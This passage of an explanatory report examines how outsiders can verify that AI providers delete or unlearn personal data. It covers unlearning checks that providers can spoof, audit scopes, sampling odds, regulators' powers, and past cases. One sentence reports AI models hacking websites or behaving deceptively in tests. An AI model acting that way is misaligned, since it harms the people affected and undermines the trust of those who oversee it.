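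The check is more sensitive if the data's owner plants a signal in advance. The owner can alter the data so that a model trained on it responds strangely to a secret trigger, then test whether the trigger still works after the company claims to have unlearned the data. But *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that most such methods work only for a small set of samples chosen and modified before training. Nobody altered the clinic's email in this way, so most of these methods could not check whether it had been removed.

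A dishonest company can also try to pass the check without removing what its model learned from the data. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed two procedures that let a provider pass both of the main types of verification they identified while keeping the information. This is possible partly because a check covers only certain signs that a model remembers the data, and a company can remove those signs without removing everything the model learned.

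A transcript of a full retraining run without the email would be better evidence, but unlearning was supposed to avoid the expense of retraining. Even then, the old model would still exist until the company deleted it. If the company had published its weights, anyone who had downloaded them could keep using the model trained on Ana's diagnosis.

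## Audits, certificates and regulators' investigations

Outside tests can't confirm a provider's claim that it deleted a model or never stored the clinic's email. Someone would have to go into the company, inspect its systems and question its staff. Auditors do this for a fee, and regulators have legal powers to do it.

### What the main audits cover

Business customers often ask an AI provider for its SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, and an accounting firm hired by the provider writes the report. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the provider's controls are suitably designed on one date. If the provider promises to delete prompts after 30 days, the auditor might read the policy and look at the setting meant to enforce it. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually 3 to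 12 months. The auditor might pick days from that period and check whether the deletion job ran.

The provider chooses much of what the auditor looks at. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional. One privacy criterion, close to purpose limitation, is that the company uses personal information only for the purposes it has identified. If the provider leaves privacy out, the auditor may test passwords and access rights thoroughly without checking whether prompts go into a training set. The provider also describes the system under audit and can exclude its suppliers' controls. The developer of the patient's agent could therefore have an excellent SOC 2 report that leaves out the inference provider, which receives the clinic's email at almost every step.

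Three ISO standards cover management systems, meaning how an organisation sets rules, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes. ISO 27001 is for information security, ISO 27701 for privacy and ISO 42001 for AI. A certification body first reviews documents, then interviews staff and examines some records. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check each year. ISO 27701 is the most relevant to the patient's concern, because under it a processor should use personal data only for the purposes its customer has instructed. Under ISO 42001, an organisation should record where the data for its AI systems came from. An auditor can ask for those records but would not normally search a training set for emails.

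GDPR certification, under Article 42, applies to specific processing operations, so a provider could seek it only for the processing it does to answer customers' requests. A data protection authority or the EDPB approves the criteria, and the provider must give the certifier access to its processing. Such a certificate suits a promise about retrieved data better than one for a whole management system. But certification is voluntary, and the provider decides which operations to submit.

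Customers can use their audit right under Article 28 to ask their own questions, but large providers usually want them to accept existing SOC 2 or ISO reports first. These providers' contracts also limit how often a customer can inspect and set how much notice it must give. A hospital group may be able to negotiate broader rights. The small developer of the patient's agent probably can't, and Ana has no contract.

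| Check | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the auditor samples | Are retention and training use tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Provider | Provider | Policies and settings on one date | Only the design of the controls, if in scope |
| SOC 2 Type II | Provider | Provider | Records from several months | Retention if in scope; training only if the provider has a control for it |
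| ISO 27001 | Provider | Provider | Interviews and security records | Deletion procedures, perhaps; training rarely |
| ISO 27701 | Provider | Provider | Interviews and records of personal data use | Procedures for both, with some records |
| ISO 42001 | Provider | Provider | Records of how the AI was developed | Mainly procedures for training data |
| GDPR certification | Company applying | Company picks the operations; regulators approve the criteria | The chosen operations | Both, if the criteria and operations cover them |
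| Article 28 audit | Usually the customer | The contract | Whatever the customer requests within the contract | Both, if the contract allows it |

The selection of evidence can change the result even when everyone is honest. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for the engineering quality of AI agents that separately grades the strength of the evidence, from documentation up to independent testing. They used language models to judge 30 public agent programs from their code and documents. Under their rules, no program could score above 2 on the 0-to-7 scale without evidence from actual runs. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when they judged a different selection. Nobody has validated the scale yet, but a company that prepares the files for its own auditor makes the same kind of selection.

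*Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) suggests questions that need evidence from an agent's runs, such as whether it accesses data outside its task or retains information unnecessarily. An auditor could give the agent an invented clinic email that mentions dialysis, have it reschedule the appointment, and then search the developer's databases for the mention of dialysis. Few standard audits require such a test.

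### What a sample of 25 can miss

Auditors rarely check every record. Suppose a provider runs thousands of deletion jobs a year and 2% of them fail, leaving prompts on the disk. If an auditor checks n jobs at random and f is the share that fail, the probability of finding no failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 25 jobs this gives:

0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60

The auditor would miss the problem about 60% of the time. The table shows how this changes with the failure rate.

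| Share of deletion jobs that fail | Chance that 25 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 2% | 60% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Auditors often test an automatic control on a single case. They reason that a program does the same thing each time unless someone changes it, and they test separately how the company approves changes. This works well for a deletion script with a clear list of folders, but it won't reveal a folder that someone forgot to list. Even if the auditor finds a failed job, they can record it in the report as an exception and still give a favourable overall opinion.

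Deliberate misuse is harder to detect by sampling because it may happen only once. Suppose an engineer exports a batch of emails to the training team on one day of the year. An auditor who examines the access records for 25 randomly chosen days has a 25 in 365 chance of picking that day, or just under 7%. If the engineer left no record, the auditor won't find the export in a sample of any size. The auditor also draws the sample from a list that the company supplies, which raises the problem Zhao described with incomplete logs.

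The auditor could work backwards from the training team's storage, picking 25 files and asking where each came from. The company would have to explain any file of fetched emails in the sample, even if nobody had recorded the export. The auditor could also compare the amount of storage the company pays for with the amount it says it uses. Neither test covers storage that the company has hidden, but both check more than the written policy. An outside customer can't run either test.

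Auditors also find things that other methods miss. An auditor can ask an engineer what happens to prompts when a request fails, and may hear about a debugging folder that isn't in any document. Researchers who inspect the software on Apple's servers can't interview the engineers who run those servers.

### What regulators can demand

If a company refuses to show an auditor a database, the auditor can write a critical report or resign, but a regulator can compel access. Article 58 of the GDPR lets regulators carry out audits, enter a company's premises, obtain access to the personal data it holds, and order it to provide information. They can also ban processing, order the deletion of data and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Irish law allows the Data Protection Commission's officers to question people during an inspection. In the UK,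 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO the power to call people to interviews.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses civil investigative demands, which can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand.

Regulators can also act for people outside the contract. Ana can complain without knowing which inference provider the agent used or whether it had zero data retention. The regulator can ask the agent's developer, then go to the provider and demand records that neither sister could obtain.

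Some regulators' orders cover trained models as well as data. The EDPB wrote in a 2024 opinion that an authority could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data if less drastic measures wouldn't be enough. The FTC had already obtained such an order in 2021 against Everalbum, which made a photo storage app. Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it kept them indefinitely. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos, then confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC therefore still relied on the company's word that no copy remained.

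Regulators use their strongest powers sparingly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission ordered the Department of Social Protection to establish a valid legal basis within nine months for processing biometric data in a registration scheme, or stop the processing. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* counts 13 site visits in 2025, to places such as restaurants, doctors' surgeries and solicitors' offices that had failed to answer people's requests or cooperate with complaints. Looking for a hidden copy in an AI provider's data centre would take more staff and different skills.

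### How regulators supervised AI companies

Most of the Irish regulator's work on AI happens before any inspection would be possible. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies consult the regulator before launching a product, and it tries to influence the design before any processing starts. From 2021 to 2025 it dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way, including agents, from companies such as Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By May 2026, AI had grown to a quarter of its contact with controllers, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

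The Data Protection Commission (2026) relied mostly on written evidence, and says it assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments, descriptions of safeguards and compliance documents. Most cases ended with recommendations, and the Commission reports significant improvements in areas including transparency, legal basis and data minimisation. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, adds that 72% of the Commission's supervision decisions involved transparency.

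This kind of supervision can prevent harm with little effort. If the regulator persuades a company not to save whole emails in an agent's memory, nobody has to look for those copies later. But documents written before a launch can't show what the service stored six months afterwards. The commitments on private messages that the Data Protection Commission announced in December therefore need checking once the products are in use.

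When talks fail, the regulator can go to court, as it did in August 2024 when it went to Ireland's High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and later made the commitment permanent. A promise to a court is easier to enforce than one to a regulator, but someone still has to discover a breach.

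The ICO took a similar approach. In 2025 it set up a programme to supervise the developers of large general-purpose models, and chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data, according to Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026). On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of them had made or committed to changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok that is still under way.

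Both examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* concern documents. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the separate purposes for which it processes personal data while developing models. Apple said it would add details of its purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documentation and its assessment of legitimate interests. These changes help someone like Ana, who never agreed to anything, read what a company says it does, but they aren't evidence that anyone has searched a training set.

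*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expects developers to show that their safeguards materially reduce risk, and that it says it is monitoring their progress. The ICO acknowledges that current training practices make complying with UK data protection law technically difficult, and has raised the problem with the government. Its work on agents is at an earlier stage. It has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and deployments, and collected evidence from developers and other experts until 20 November.

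In the United States, the FTC has used compulsory powers. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long. It sought marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

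The FTC's investigation began with incidents in which AI models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it may never examine what happens to retrieved email. But the evidence the FTC has demanded could reveal whether the company broke a privacy promise. Marketing materials and privacy policies show what the company told customers, incident records may show what it did, and executives can explain any difference under oath. The FTC has not announced any findings.

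Voluntary audits are growing alongside these investigations. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House plan that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The audits are meant to improve safety, so an auditor could complete one without checking whether a provider keeps its customers' prompts.

### Three failures and how people found them

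Facebook is the best-known example of a company that received a favourable assessment during a serious failure. A 2012 FTC order required it to have an independent assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC, which Facebook chose as its assessor, concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. PwC judged the controls against a description of the programme provided by Facebook's managers.

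By then, Facebook knew about a major breach of its rules. A researcher's personality quiz had collected data from the people who took it and from their friends, and the researcher had passed the data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. It turned out to cover up to 87 million people. The Guardian reported on the transfer in December 2015, in the middle of PwC's assessment period. Most people learned of its scale in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, spoke to journalists. The quiz-takers' friends were in much the same position as Ana, because someone they knew had given an app access to their data.

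In its 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook enforced its rules for app developers less strictly for apps that made it money, and never told its assessor, PwC. PwC could examine the written rules, but the problem was how Facebook applied them. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty. The new order required the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently rather than rely primarily on what managers said. It also let the FTC approve or remove the assessor. These changes address the two main weaknesses of a SOC 2 report, in which the company chooses the auditor and describes the system.

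Amazon kept children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. The US government's 2023 complaint, brought on the FTC's behalf, alleged that even when parents asked, Amazon failed to delete written transcripts from all its databases. The FTC said the recordings gave Amazon valuable data for training Alexa, because children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. Hahn and Alva cite the case as a reason to honour deletion requests and keep the deleted data out of training.

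Campaigners had found signs of the problem four years earlier. They told a children's version of Amazon's Echo speaker some facts, deleted the recordings as a parent would, and found that the speaker could still repeat the facts. In the same year, Amazon told a US senator that it was still working to ensure that deleted transcripts did not remain in its other storage systems. The campaigners' test worked only because the speaker still used the retained copy. It would have missed a transcript in a forgotten database, which could have been found only through Amazon's own admission or by an investigator with access.

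More recently, some customers have questioned whether auditors did the work at all. Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. In March 2026, an anonymous author on Substack accused it of supplying invented evidence and ready-written conclusions, which audit firms signed with little checking. Delve denied this, saying that it offers templates and that independent auditors issue the final reports. The author claimed to have worked for a former customer, and said the investigation began after an email about a leaked spreadsheet of clients' confidential reports. By the author's account, hundreds of the reports contained nearly identical text. A developer's customer normally receives only one report, so it could not have noticed the repetition.

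### Penalties and people who talk

None of these discoveries came from a routine audit. Technical evidence alone may not be enough for outsiders, though, because technical checks have trouble with a company that deliberately hides a copy. The law has an advantage there because it can make concealment dangerous for the people who would have to carry it out.

In 2016, hackers stole data about 57 million of Uber's users and drivers while the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, then Uber's security chief, arranged for the company to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had not taken or stored any data. No hardware signature or log would have exposed that lie. Uber's new management investigated and disclosed the breach in 2017. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and he received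 three years' probation.

Insiders can also reveal that a company doesn't know where its data is. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged in 2022 that Twitter did not reliably delete the data of people who closed their accounts, in some cases because it had lost track of the data, and that it had misled regulators about this. Twitter called his allegations inaccurate. An outside tester could hardly have discovered such a problem. EU law prohibits employers from retaliating against people who report breaches of data protection rules.

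Legal penalties work only if companies expect to pay them. If a company thinks it has a 1 in 50 chance of being caught, breaking the rule is profitable on average unless the fine exceeds fifty times the gain. Delay weakens the threat further. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), the Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million so far because a court must confirm each fine before it is due. A company may lose money much sooner if customers leave after a scandal.

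The chance that someone reports misuse of data depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows about an improper training set has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 14% with three people and about 79% with 30. Technical controls can therefore help whistleblowers. If one engineer can copy the clinic's email with a single command, nobody else may ever know. If copying it requires a new software release, a second person's approval and a log entry, more people have to take part, and any of them would have evidence to show a regulator.
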